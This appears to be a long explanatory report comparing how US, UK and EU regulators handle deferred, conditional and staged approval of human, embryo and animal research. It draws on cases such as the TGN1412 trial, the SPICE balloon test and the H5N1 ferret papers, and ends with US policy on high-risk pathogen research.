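When a US ethics committee defers a study, the researcher has to persuade the committee to change its mind. The Common Rule sets no deadline for the second review and does not treat a long silence as approval. The OHRP guidance does not limit how many times a committee may defer the same study, so an objection that nobody can settle could delay the study indefinitely.

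For most UK research other than drug trials, HRA's *The approvals process for non-CTIMPs*, which covers applications since 28 April 2026, distinguishes a favourable opinion with conditions from a provisional opinion. A provisional opinion means the ethics committee cannot yet support the study and is asking the sponsor for more information. The sponsor has 60 days to reply. If it neither replies nor obtains an extension, the committee gives an unfavourable opinion.

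Once the committee has a complete reply, it has ten days to give a favourable opinion, with or without conditions, or an unfavourable one. It cannot give a second provisional opinion. It can send back a reply that does not address its concerns, and the ten days do not start until the sponsor has dealt with all of them. But if the reply is complete and an expert is still unconvinced, the members have to decide whether the objection is serious enough to stop the study.

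Drug trials follow a similar timetable, and the ethics committee and the MHRA send the sponsor a combined set of questions. According to the HRA's *The approvals process for applications*, the MHRA treats the application as rejected if the 60 days pass without a reply or an agreed extension. If either body needs independent expert advice, the first review can take up to 120 days instead of 30. Review of the sponsor's reply can take up to 40 days instead of ten, or 70 for an advanced therapy such as gene therapy.

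In a UK ethics review, the sponsor must obtain a favourable opinion before the study can start, even if the committee misses its own deadline.

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation (No 536/2014) is stricter about conditions but more generous to sponsors when officials are late. Under Article 8, a country may authorise a trial subject to conditions only if those conditions could not, by their nature, be met at the time of authorisation. A sponsor can change the protocol to exclude aspirin users before the decision, so that change would not normally qualify as a condition. If the sponsor misses the deadline for answering questions about the joint scientific assessment, its application lapses. But if a country fails to announce its decision in time, the conclusion of the joint assessment becomes its decision, so a trial can be authorised by default if that conclusion is favourable.

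The FDA has the initial burden of objecting to a drug trial. A company that wants to test a new drug in people submits an investigational new drug application and normally waits 30 days. If the FDA has not imposed a clinical hold by then, the trial can begin as far as the agency is concerned.

An FDA reviewer's criticism binds the company only if the agency imposes a clinical hold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) describes the agency's other comments, such as advice on trial design, as "solely advisory", and the company does not have to change the trial or even reply. This matters most in Phase 1, where a poor design is not by itself a ground for a hold.

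According to the FDA, a hold may be complete or partial, so an objection to one part of a programme need not stop all of it. The company must answer the issues the agency has raised, and the FDA must reply in writing within 30 days of receiving a complete response. The company may resume the trial only after the agency tells it that it can, so the agency's silence no longer allows the trial to proceed.

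| Who is deciding | If the applicant does not reply | If the decision is late |
|---|---|---|
| US ethics committee | The study cannot start | The study cannot start |
| UK ethics committee | Unfavourable opinion after 60 days, unless it agrees to an extension | The study cannot start |
| EU country | The application lapses | The joint conclusion becomes the country's decision |
| FDA, before a hold | The trial can go ahead, because the agency's comments are only advisory | The trial can go ahead after 30 days |
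| FDA, during a hold | The hold continues | The hold continues |

Under the FDA's approach, the agency must justify its objection promptly, but if a concern takes longer than 30 days to investigate, the first volunteers may have taken the drug before the agency objects. The agency can still suspend the trial then, which protects later volunteers more than those who have already had a dose.

Ethics review makes this less dangerous, because a drug trial in the United States generally needs an ethics committee's approval as well. A weakness in a Phase 1 design that gives the FDA no grounds for a hold could still prevent the committee from finding that the study minimises risk. Ethics approval can also depend on the FDA's review. Committees at the University of Rochester, for example, may make approval conditional on proof that the FDA's 30 days have passed without a hold.

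## Conditions, stages and stop rules

A body that approves a study over an open objection can attach conditions that limit the damage if the objector turns out to be right. Some conditions fix a problem before the work begins, while others let it begin but make the problem easier to notice in time. The grouping in the table is an interpretation, since regulators do not sort their conditions by the objections they address.

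| Condition | Objection it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-start condition | Something identifiable is missing, such as a safeguard, a document or a test result | Whether the study is worth doing |
| Limit on scope or scale | One group, procedure or site is too risky | Whether the remaining work is safe |
| Staged approval | The risk is uncertain, and early results would reveal it | Harm that appears only after the next stage has begun |
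| Shorter term | The evidence may soon change | Harm that occurs before the renewal date |
| Extra reporting | The committee would not otherwise hear of a problem | Almost everything else, because a report does not change the work |
| Return to the committee | The applicant cannot yet describe a later step well enough | The whole objection to that step |
| Stop rule | The harm would give an early warning | Harm that is sudden, delayed or irreversible |

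An objection that the design cannot answer the research question is the hardest to resolve with conditions, stages or stop rules, because only a better design would resolve it. For example, requiring monthly reports does not make a trial with no comparison group more informative, and a stop rule only ends the trial sooner.

Staged approval is much better suited to doubts about feasibility, as with the step-by-step plan for the Crick embryos. Doubts about competence usually call for a condition that must be met before work starts, or for a limit that keeps the unproven person away from the risky procedure.

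Limits on scope are often standard terms that apply to every project. HFEA's *Standard Licence Conditions* bar a research centre from starting any new licensable activity until the authority has added it to the licence. Embryos obtained for one project cannot go to another. The centre must also admit inspectors at all reasonable times and supply information for an inspection within 28 days of a written request, so the authority does not have to rely on what the researchers choose to report.

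### Who checks, and when approval takes effect

A US ethics committee can name a non-member to check that a researcher has met its conditions, because HHS does not count the check as a further review of the study. The checker needs more expertise when a condition requires more judgement. For example, if the committee has asked for a plan to tell participants their heart test results and refer them for care, HHS suggests that someone like a cardiologist confirm that the plan is medically appropriate. For a simplified consent form, the chair might check that a 13-year-old could follow it and that it still describes the risks accurately.

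Work with participants cannot begin until the checker accepts the response. If the checker rejects it, the researcher can try again or submit a modified proposal. A researcher who does neither has no approval, even though the committee voted for the study. The committee's records must list every condition, the date the checker found them all satisfied and the date approval took effect.

If the researcher and a checker other than the chair disagree about whether a response is good enough, HHS recommends that they consult the chair or refer the question to the full committee. HHS makes no recommendation for disputes in which the chair is the checker. It also does not recommend consulting the expert whose objection led to the condition, although that expert may be best able to judge whether the response answers it.

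Researchers sometimes propose other changes while still working to meet the conditions. The chair or an experienced member can approve a minor change, but anything larger must go back to a full meeting. This stops a researcher and a checker from gradually agreeing on a study that the committee never reviewed.

### Fifty patients before three hundred

An ethics committee's conditions normally hold up a new study until the researcher meets them, but when the FDA gives a medical device trial "approval with conditions", the company can meet most of them while the trial is under way. Under the guidance in FDA (2014), *FDA Decisions for Investigational Device Exemption Clinical Investigations*, the company may start enrolling patients at once if an ethics committee has also approved the trial. It then has 45 days to deal with the issues in the FDA's letter.

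The FDA reserves this decision for problems that need not delay enrolment of the first patient. For example, the company can correct a problem with a check-up late in the trial before any patient reaches it. Errors in the consent form are an exception, and the company must correct them before it enrols anyone, though the FDA may read the corrected form afterwards.

The FDA can use staged approval, which permits one step at a time, when a question will take longer than 45 days to answer but need not delay the first patients. The guidance describes a company that wants to test a permanent implant in 300 patients at ten hospitals. The FDA at first refuses because laboratory tests have not shown that the implant will last, and because the plan does not exclude people with severe kidney disease, for whom the trial's scans would be dangerous.

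The company excludes those patients and supplies more durability data. The data strongly suggest that the implant will last, but the FDA wants longer tests before 300 people receive it. The agency therefore allows up to 50 patients at five hospitals while the laboratory continues testing. Two months later, with 37 patients enrolled, the company submits good results and the FDA allows the full 300.

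The exclusion fully resolves the objection about kidney disease, but staging resolves the one about durability only for later patients. If the implant had failed its longer tests, 37 people would already have had one implanted. The FDA accepted that risk because the earlier data were encouraging. Without such data, a limit of 50 would have been much harder to defend.

The size of a stage also affects how well it works. If the FDA wants to see a week of safety data on the first 30 patients, the guidance suggests approving 50, so that enrolment can continue while officials review the results. But this means up to 20 more people may receive the device before anyone has finished examining the data on the first 30.

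Staging does not suit every trial. Early results can reveal which patients received the device, which may bias the rest of the study. They can also lead the company to redesign the device, so that earlier and later patients test different versions. In either case, the FDA may prefer a separate small study first.

In the same example, the FDA leaves an objection open. The company plans to compare its patients with records of people treated in the past, but the FDA thinks those records no longer reflect current care and wants a randomised comparison group. However, in 2012 Congress barred the agency from refusing a device trial on the grounds that its results might not support approval for sale.

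In one version of the example, the company adds the comparison group. In another, it declines, and the FDA approves the study for all 300 patients but tells the company that the design will probably not support an application to sell the implant. The law lets the company take that commercial risk, but the patients share it, because they accept a permanent implant in a study whose results may be of limited use. An ethics committee could still refuse the trial for that reason.

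### One volunteer before the rest

On 13 March 2006, at a clinical trials unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received TGN1412, a drug that no human had taken before. Two other volunteers received a placebo. TGN1412, made for the German company TeGenero, was an antibody designed to stimulate T cells, which help direct the immune system. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the six men in intensive care, describe what happened to them in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*.

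The staff gave the infusions ten minutes apart, starting at 8 a.m., and the last of the six men received the drug at 9 a.m. Five of them developed severe headaches, all at least 50 minutes after their doses. The first man therefore could not have reported a headache before 8.50 a.m., when the fifth man was due to receive the drug.

Each man's blood pressure fell about four hours after his infusion. Within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. Their immune systems had released large amounts of cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

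All six men reacted within about an hour and a half, so waiting two hours after the first dose would probably have revealed that something was wrong. Waiting a day would have shown how dangerous the reaction was. Either delay could have spared the other five men.

Reviewers had foreseen this kind of reaction but had not questioned the timetable. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), neither the MHRA's medical assessor nor the ethics committee in Brent, north-west London, queried the short intervals between volunteers. In a letter to the committee on TeGenero's headed paper, an immunologist considered the risk of a cytokine reaction low but did not rule it out. The immunologist promised close monitoring, which does little to protect volunteers who have already received the drug.

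The government asked a group of experts led by Gordon Duff to recommend changes. The group advised researchers running similar trials to give the first dose to one person and allow enough time for a reaction before giving any more, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. Researchers now call this sentinel dosing.

The Royal Statistical Society went further and wanted a "proper interval" between each volunteer and the next, unless the researchers could show that the risk was low enough to treat people together. Its working party saw little reason for simultaneous dosing beyond speed, cost, convenience and more uniform measurements. One design it suggested treats volunteers in pairs, with one person receiving the drug and the other a placebo. With six pairs at each dose, this design needs five waits per dose. TeGenero had planned to test four doses,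 each in a group of eight volunteers, so day-long waits would have added 20 days to the trial.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* calls for one person in each group to receive the drug before the others, along with one person on placebo if the trial uses a placebo. The researchers wait, review the results and may then dose the rest of the group. In a trial with four groups and one-day waits, this adds only four days.

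The quicker method works well against a reaction like the one to TGN1412, which harmed everyone who took the drug, but less well against rarer harms. If a drug seriously injures one person in six, the first volunteer has a five-in-six chance of avoiding injury, and the others may then receive it together. Waiting after each volunteer would allow the trial to stop at the first injury. Neither method protects the first person to be harmed, so the starting dose matters at least as much as the timetable.

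### Writing a stop rule

A wait is useful only if the researchers have decided beforehand what they would do about a bad result. A stop rule names an event or measurement at which the work must halt. The EMA wants these rules to be unambiguous and to stop dosing immediately. In trials on healthy volunteers, they must cover at least two situations:

- one volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused;
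- two volunteers in the same group have severe reactions that the drug may have caused, even if neither counts as serious.

In drug safety, "serious" refers to the outcome, such as death or a hospital stay, and "severe" refers to the intensity. For example, a crippling headache that passes within an hour is severe but not serious.

The trial's protocol must also state whether a halt is temporary or final. Researchers can restart without fresh permission only if they meet terms already in the protocol, and they may not repeat a dose that triggered a rule against going higher. They can extend the planned review of one group's results before dosing the next, but they need the regulator's agreement to shorten it.

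These rules leave more room for judgement than they appear to, because somebody still has to decide whether the drug may have caused a symptom such as a headache. *Stopping rules for dose escalation* accepts that such decisions involve subjective judgement and is wary of rigid rules that are only "spuriously quantitative". The EMA suggests that sponsors consider including independent experts in the group that reviews the data, which seems particularly sensible where stopping would cost the sponsor money.

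A stop rule also fails if the results it depends on arrive too late. In the TGN1412 trial, an outside laboratory analysed the volunteers' blood eight hours after the infusions, so the doctors did not have the results while the men were deteriorating. A rule based on those results could not have protected anyone who received the drug that morning. The Royal Statistical Society therefore recommended that protocols state how long each safety result takes to come back.

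### A stage gate for a balloon test

Staged approval can also deal with objections that have little to do with the danger of the next step. In 2011 a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground and spray it into the air. The water would have been harmless, but critics objected that the test might lead to a way of cooling the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere.

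The research councils that funded SPICE made the test wait for the verdict of an independent panel, an arrangement known as a stage gate. The team had to satisfy the panel on five points:

- it had identified the risks, and they were acceptable and under control;
- the test complied with the relevant regulations;
- the team had explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly;
- it had described possible uses and effects of the technology and arranged to keep them under review;
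- it had ways of finding out what the public and interested groups thought.

The panel met in June 2011. It was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three points, and the councils postponed the test in September. The researchers cancelled it in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a dispute over a patent application from people connected with the project. Their laboratory and modelling work continued.

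A US ethics committee could not have raised most of these concerns, because it must disregard the long-range effects of applying the results. The funders could and did, while the test was still easy to stop. The five criteria did not mention patents, which helped to end the test, but the delay gave people time to discover that problem. This is an advantage of stages over a single approval with a long list of conditions.

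### Suspending approval

If researchers break a condition or new evidence makes a study look more dangerous, somebody must be able to stop it. The body that set the condition does not always have that power. The MHRA suspended the TGN1412 trial the day after the infusions. According to the Royal Statistical Society, legal advice that month had concluded that a UK ethics committee could not suspend or end its favourable opinion of a drug trial. The committee could only write to the MHRA with its concerns, although it could still suspend its opinion of other research.

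Regulators can also ask for a voluntary pause. After the London trial, the MHRA identified six first-in-human studies, either approved or awaiting approval, that raised similar concerns and had not begun. All six sponsors agreed to wait for expert advice. They had just seen a trial go disastrously wrong, so sponsors may not cooperate as readily in ordinary times.

The FDA can put a device trial on clinical hold, as it can a drug trial, if the company ignores the FDA's conditions or replies in a way that raises doubts about safety. For less serious gaps, it may approve the trial with conditions again and allow another 45 days. The FDA guidance sets no limit on how often it can do this, so a minor issue could stay open for much of a short trial.

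US ethics committees can halt part of a running study without formally suspending it. For example, if researchers discover a new risk, the committee may decide at its next review of the study to let current participants continue but forbid new enrolment until a committee member has checked a revised consent form. HHS does not treat this as a suspension that the committee must report to the government. This makes it easier for a committee to act early, but official counts of suspensions therefore leave out some of these partial halts.

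Neither the HHS nor the FDA guidance reports how often researchers meet their conditions, meet them late or ignore them. The FDA publishes yearly figures on the studies that companies still owe after a drug has gone on sale, but a company already earning money from a drug has different reasons to comply than a team waiting to begin.

The missing figures matter most for conditions that apply after the work has started. Researchers have no approval and cannot lawfully begin until they meet the pre-start conditions, but once they have started, they can carry on without submitting a required report until someone notices. US committees already record the date on which researchers satisfy their conditions, so they could publish at least some of the figures with little extra work.

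### When a condition is vague

The main weakness of conditional approval is that a vague condition leaves the unresolved judgement to someone with less authority than the committee. If the committee asks for "adequate monitoring", whoever checks the response has to decide what is adequate, and that may be an administrator or a single member who would rather not reopen the argument. The study is then approved even though nobody with the power to refuse it has decided whether the objection was right.

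The review of TGN1412 came close to this. The Brent committee was willing to support the trial once it had a complete reply to its questions, and it left the final decision to its alternate vice-chair. Its requests included a clinical immunologist's report on the drug's toxicology data, but it did not say what the immunologist had to conclude. Three immunologists responded, and only the letter on TeGenero's letterhead directly addressed the design of the trial. The committee confirmed its support on 14 February 2006, four weeks before the infusions.

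HHS tries to prevent this by requiring clearly stated limits for any substantial change. The University of Georgia's *IRB Review of Modifications Required for Approval* gives its committees similar advice, telling them either to be "as prescriptive as possible" or to describe what an acceptable response would look like. A committee worried about a cytokine reaction could have replaced "an immunologist should review the toxicology report" with these requirements:

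- One volunteer receives the drug first. One other may receive a placebo at the same time.
- Nobody else receives a dose for at least 24 hours.
- Before the next dose, a doctor independent of the sponsor reviews the first volunteer's symptoms, vital signs and cytokine results, and signs a statement that no stop rule applies.
- If any volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, all dosing stops until the regulator and the committee agree that it can resume.

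An administrator could check that the protocol contains each of these. The 24-hour interval is only an example, and the committee would need an immunologist's advice on the right interval before it voted.

Better wording would not have helped if nobody had thought to ask about the interval. But writing the condition out this way makes the omission harder to miss, because a member who must specify when the second volunteer may receive the drug will see that the protocol allows only ten minutes.

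## When the applicant's training is incomplete

Some regulators refuse to appoint an applicant until the training is complete. Others approve the study but do not let the work start until the certificate arrives, or let the applicant begin under the supervision of someone already competent. The right choice depends on what the training is meant to prevent and whether anyone else can make up for the missing training in the meantime.

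### Training as a bar to appointment

The HFEA is strictest with the person responsible for an embryo research project. It does not formally appoint anyone to this role until they have completed its Person Responsible Entry Programme (PREP), a self-assessment of how well they understand the relevant legislation. Candidates for research projects fill in a form downloaded from the HFEA's website.

The HFEA's *General Directions 0008* (2024) require applicants for a new research licence, and centres that want to replace their person responsible, to give the PREP certificate number of the person they propose for that role. The HFEA does not normally consider an application until it is complete.

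This strictness makes sense because the person responsible has a legal duty to supervise everyone else. A junior embryologist who does not know the rules can work beside a colleague who does, and the directions allow staff at a new treatment clinic to be either fully trained or "in a programme of supervised training". The person responsible does not have this option, and if they do not understand the law, there may be nobody else in the laboratory whose job is to notice.

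Passing PREP does not make someone suitable for the role. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* allows the HFEA to substitute a new person responsible only if that person consents and the HFEA is satisfied that they are suitable to supervise the work. An HFEA newsletter to clinics lists qualifications and experience as requirements separate from the PREP test.

No known minutes show an HFEA committee deciding an application while the candidate's PREP was outstanding. The rule on incomplete applications means that such a case would rarely reach a committee, but the HFEA can make exceptions. The same list also requires evidence of ethics approval. HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes* (2016) show that the committee renewed the Crick licence while this evidence was still missing for gene editing.

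The HFEA could likewise make obtaining a missing PREP certificate a pre-start condition for a new project, because no work would be under way. This would save little time, though, since a candidate can take the test long before applying. The condition would be much more disruptive at a laboratory that is already running, because no licensed work can lawfully take place without a person responsible to supervise it.

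The bar can therefore cause problems when a person responsible leaves suddenly. HFEA's *Clinic Focus* (2025) warns clinics that replacing one can take a few months, including two to three weeks to check the committee's minutes. The current postholder remains legally responsible until the HFEA releases those minutes. If that person can no longer do the job, the licence holder must tell the HFEA immediately, but the proposed substitute cannot take over until the HFEA finds them suitable. The newsletter suggests that clinics have other staff take the test in advance.

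A spare certificate helps only if its holder is otherwise qualified. In September 2025 Graham James, who chairs the Licence Committee, told the HFEA's board that some clinics were finding it hard to appoint suitably qualified people, and that rapid turnover in the role could be a sign of turbulence and non-compliance (HFEA, *Minutes of Authority meeting*, 2025). A short test on the law is unlikely to be the main obstacle for clinics that are finding it hard to appoint someone.

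A certificate can also go out of date. When the PREP test moved to a new website in May 2025, the HFEA (2025) did not require existing holders to retake any of it. Its compliance staff can order an individual to repeat PREP within 21 working days, but the directions set no regular interval for retaking it. By contrast, the US policy of July 2026 on dangerous pathogens calls for annual training.

### Training as a pre-start condition

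US ethics committees usually have less reason to refuse a study over a missing training certificate. The Common Rule does not require a committee to find that the researcher has completed a course. A committee can therefore approve the study and, as HHS allows, require the certificate before the study starts, without making participants any less safe.

An administrator can check that the applicant has completed the training because the committee has already decided to accept the certificate as proof. The administrator only has to confirm that the certificate exists, names the right person and covers the right course. HHS likewise lets office staff check proof of clinical privileges, which are a hospital's permission for a doctor to perform particular procedures.

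An ethics certificate shows that someone completed a course, while clinical privileges show that a hospital allowed a doctor to do the procedure on its patients. The hospital may have looked at the doctor's training, past cases and complications before it agreed. The administrator does not repeat that assessment and would not be qualified to. If the hospital assessed the doctor carelessly, the ethics committee's check would not reveal it.

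An administrator cannot confirm that a researcher is "adequately skilled" in the way they can confirm that the researcher has completed a course. Someone has to decide which skills matter, how good is good enough, and whether the researcher's record shows it. If a committee refers this question to its office staff, they will probably check only the paperwork.

### Working under supervision

UK law on animal research treats knowledge and skill separately. Under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, anyone who carries out a regulated procedure on a living animal needs a personal licence from the Home Office. The project and the establishment also need licences. Before applying for a personal licence, a researcher takes training modules on the law, ethics, animal care and the recognition of pain, and further modules for work such as surgery.

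A researcher can hold the licence before being competent in every procedure it covers. For example, they may be competent to inject mice but still need supervision to operate on them. New holders work under supervision until someone assesses them as competent, and the establishment records their progress. Each establishment's named training and competency officer makes sure that this happens. A trainee typically watches a procedure first, then performs it with a supervisor beside them, and later with the supervisor within call.

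Applicants who lack the required knowledge must wait for a licence, while those who lack only practical skill can hold one but are limited in what they can do unsupervised. This is sensible because people can learn the law from a course, but they have to operate to become good at surgery. If the rules required full competence before the first procedure, trainees could qualify only if they could learn everything on models or dead animals.

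The arrangement depends heavily on the supervisor. Assessors usually work at the same establishment as the trainee and may be under pressure to finish the same project. Supervision also prevents some mistakes better than others. A supervisor can stop a trainee who is about to give the wrong dose, but may have no time to react when a needle slips.

### Does training change what researchers do?

Research ethics courses seem to teach people something. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts, Medeiros and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 66 studies covering 106 courses and about 10,000 participants. On average, people did better after training, and newer courses appeared more effective than older ones. But most such studies measure knowledge, attitudes or reasoning, and improvements in these may not change how people behave in the laboratory.

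Even ethical reasoning does not always improve with training. Antes, Wang and colleagues (2010) asked 173 people taking existing US courses in the responsible conduct of research how they would handle realistic problems. Their decisions were no more ethical after the courses, and were worse on business matters such as bidding for contracts. Participants became more aware of some features of a problem but less inclined to seek help. Instructors volunteered their courses for the study, so the results may not represent all such teaching.

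Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2007) came closer to measuring behaviour by comparing scientists' training with the questionable practices they admitted to. They surveyed US scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health and received replies from 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career researchers. Training had no consistent link with better conduct, and early-career scientists who had received it reported more problems in how they handled data.

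The survey gives a committee little reason to treat a certificate as evidence of how someone will behave. It does not show that the courses caused the problems, however. Training may make people more likely to recognise a bad practice and admit to it, and some institutions may send people on courses because problems have already occurred.

Strong evidence that training works is even harder to find for biosafety and for good clinical practice, the international standard for running drug trials. Evaluations often test people shortly before and after a course. A higher score shows that they learned the material, but not that they later made fewer errors with consent forms or had fewer accidents with pathogens. Institutions that have to train everyone anyway could measure this at little extra cost by choosing at random which laboratories are trained first and comparing their error rates with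 those of the laboratories still waiting.

There is better evidence that watching people work is informative about their technical skill. In *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 practising surgeons in Michigan each for a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. All 20 surgeons were already qualified to operate, so no one could have found this difference by checking their basic credentials.

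### When the certificate and the objection concern the same risk

The hardest cases are those where the missing training and an expert's open objection seem to be about the same danger. Suppose a doctor wants to take liver biopsies from volunteers for research. An expert reviewer objects that the doctor has done too few biopsies to perform them safely, and the doctor has not finished the hospital's biopsy course. Requiring the course certificate would fix the missing training but might not resolve the objection, though the committee may be tempted to consider both problems solved.

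Completing the course would settle the objection only if the reviewer were worried about something the course tests. The committee can ask the reviewer whether they would withdraw the objection if the certificate arrived tomorrow. If so, the certificate is a suitable condition for starting the research. If not, the committee still has to decide whether the doctor is skilled enough, and the certificate should have little influence on that decision. At the Crick, Niakan had already passed PREP when the second reviewer questioned her team's experience with gene editing, but PREP tested embryo law, so passing it could not have resolved that concern.

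An objection about skill calls for evidence of performance. The HFEA asks for this when a clinic wants an embryologist to carry out mitochondrial donation. Besides a CV and references, the clinic must supply results from the embryologist's own work on human eggs or embryos, which the HFEA judges against these standards:

- More than 70% of the embryos survive the procedure.
- By day five, the proportion that reach the blastocyst stage is at least half of that among comparison embryos.
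- The faulty mitochondrial DNA carried over is no more than 2% on average and no more than 10% in any embryo.

The results may come from treatment, training or research, and the clinic may also submit evidence of similar work on animal eggs. Newcomers can therefore build a track record before they treat a patient, which partly answers the complaint that requiring one shuts them out.

Numbers like these can still mislead if they come from only a few attempts, and the directions set no minimum. An embryologist whose true survival rate was 50% would have at least eight survivors out of ten, enough to pass the first standard, about one time in 18. Rare harms are even harder to detect. A doctor who caused serious bleeding in one biopsy out of ten would have about a 35% chance of completing ten without any. An assessor should therefore watch how the doctor works as well as count the results.

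For the biopsy study, the committee could require the doctor to perform an agreed number of biopsies on patients who need them anyway, supervised by a specialist from outside the research team. The specialist would then have to state in writing that the doctor could work alone. The committee should ask the expert reviewer beforehand what number and standard would be enough, though it does not have to accept the answer. If the committee cannot set a standard that would make the risk acceptable, it should defer the study.

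Alternatively, the specialist could perform the research biopsies while the doctor runs the rest of the study. This meets the objection without asking the doctor to prove anything, and it may be the quickest solution when the skill is common but the doctor lacks it.

These measures work less well when the technique is so new that nobody is competent in it. A supervisor can offer only related experience, and there may be no accepted standard to meet. The team can practise on a substitute first, as Niakan's team did with stem cells, and the committee can allow a small first stage. If the first human attempt could kill someone and no substitute is similar enough to be informative, the committee has no good evidence that the team can do the work safely, even if the applicant has a certificate. It should not approve the study in that case.

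## When the decision goes to a higher body: dangerous pathogen research

The United States sends decisions about the most dangerous pathogen research to a body above the institution that wants to do it, because an accident could harm people who had no chance to consent. A badly performed research biopsy harms a volunteer who agreed to the risk, but an altered flu virus that escapes from a laboratory could kill people in other countries who never heard of the experiment.

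Another reason to send the decision to a higher body is that the institution has its own interests. A university that approves a project may gain grant money, publications and prestige, while an epidemic would mostly harm people outside the university. Even honest reviewers may give a colleague the benefit of the doubt, a concern that also arose after a volunteer died in a gene therapy trial in 1999.

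An ordinary US ethics committee would rarely review research that makes viruses more dangerous, because scientists usually do this work with cells and animals, not human subjects.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

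That autumn the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the two papers before publication. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) describes the board as an independent expert committee that advises the NIH and other federal bodies. The altered viruses already existed when the government made this request, so the board could advise on what the journals should print, but it was too late to advise against the experiments.

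In December the board recommended withholding key details of both studies, because it feared someone could use them to create and release a highly dangerous virus. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* describes this advice and what followed. CIDRAP is a research centre at the University of Minnesota, and its director, Michael Osterholm, sat on the board and later opposed part of its decision.

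Both scientists then revised their papers. Fouchier told an open meeting in February 2012 that his virus spread less easily and caused less disease than the first press reports had suggested, according to MDedge. According to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, his revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, and it gave more space to the public health benefits.

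The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It considered the new text, the views of more influenza experts, unpublished data on how the disease was spreading, and relevant security information. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after scientific review and revision.

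In the statement that MDedge quoted, the board said the new information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation". It was still concerned about dual use, the possibility that someone could use beneficial research to cause harm. But it no longer thought the papers would "immediately enable misuse" in ways that endangered public health or national security.

The board's first recommendation had also run into US export control laws, which apply when information is withheld for security reasons. CTV News reported that these laws would have made it impossible to share the missing details even with scientists who needed them. One board member said after the March meeting that the board would have preferred to keep its original advice. If this single account of a closed meeting is right, the board changed its advice partly because its preferred safeguard was unavailable.

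The government had also issued a new policy on dual-use research on the day the meeting began. According to the text in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012), the board said the policy had informed its recommendations, since officials would now examine the risks of current and future H5N1 studies. That was a reason to worry less about later experiments, but it had little bearing on whether these two papers were safe to publish.

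The six dissenters had all supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, so they did not oppose publishing all such work. Osterholm explained his vote against Fouchier's paper in a letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official to whom the board reported (*Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health*, 2012). He argued that the agenda and the choice of speakers had led to a "one-sided risk-benefit analysis", and suggested that some of the experts who addressed the board had an interest in the outcome.

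Patterson rejected the charge point by point, saying that some of his claims rested on misunderstandings and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Her reply fairly answers a complaint about procedure, but a member who sees an agenda in advance may not know what the speakers will leave out.

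The NIH had paid for both experiments, and one of its offices had organised the meeting. Even if the staff were fair, a board that relies on a funder for its briefings is less independent than its membership suggests. The public learned of Osterholm's criticisms because reporters at *Science* obtained his letter. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

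### Reviewing the work before it starts

The policy of 29 March 2012 moved the review earlier. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012), agencies had to review research that could make certain agents more lethal or more transmissible, and they could require a plan to reduce the risk. If the plan was not enough, the government could classify the research or stop funding it.

A framework adopted in 2017 added a panel in HHS to review proposals that might create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only "a handful" of experiments and let nearly all of them go ahead unchanged. This does not prove that the panel was lenient, just as the HFEA's few refusals do not prove that its Licence Committee was. The larger weakness was that the panel could review only the proposals that funding agencies such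 as the NIH chose to refer.

In 2023 the NSABB recommended widening the framework because its definition of the riskiest pathogens was too narrow. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, later criticised the secrecy, and its *High Risk Research* (2026) recommended that HHS tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of such work.

Scientists quoted in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) called the system slow, restrictive and opaque, and said that changing policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of flu and coronaviruses.

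In 2024 the Biden administration tried to clarify which experiments needed the extra review, but it left funding agencies to identify them. The Trump administration abandoned that policy. In May 2025 an executive order called for a replacement, which took 14 months. The NIH ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspended other such work until the new policy was in place, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

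### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. To fall into this category, research must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or escape immunity, or recreating an extinct agent. It must also be capable of causing significant harm to society, for example by overwhelming hospitals or damaging agriculture.

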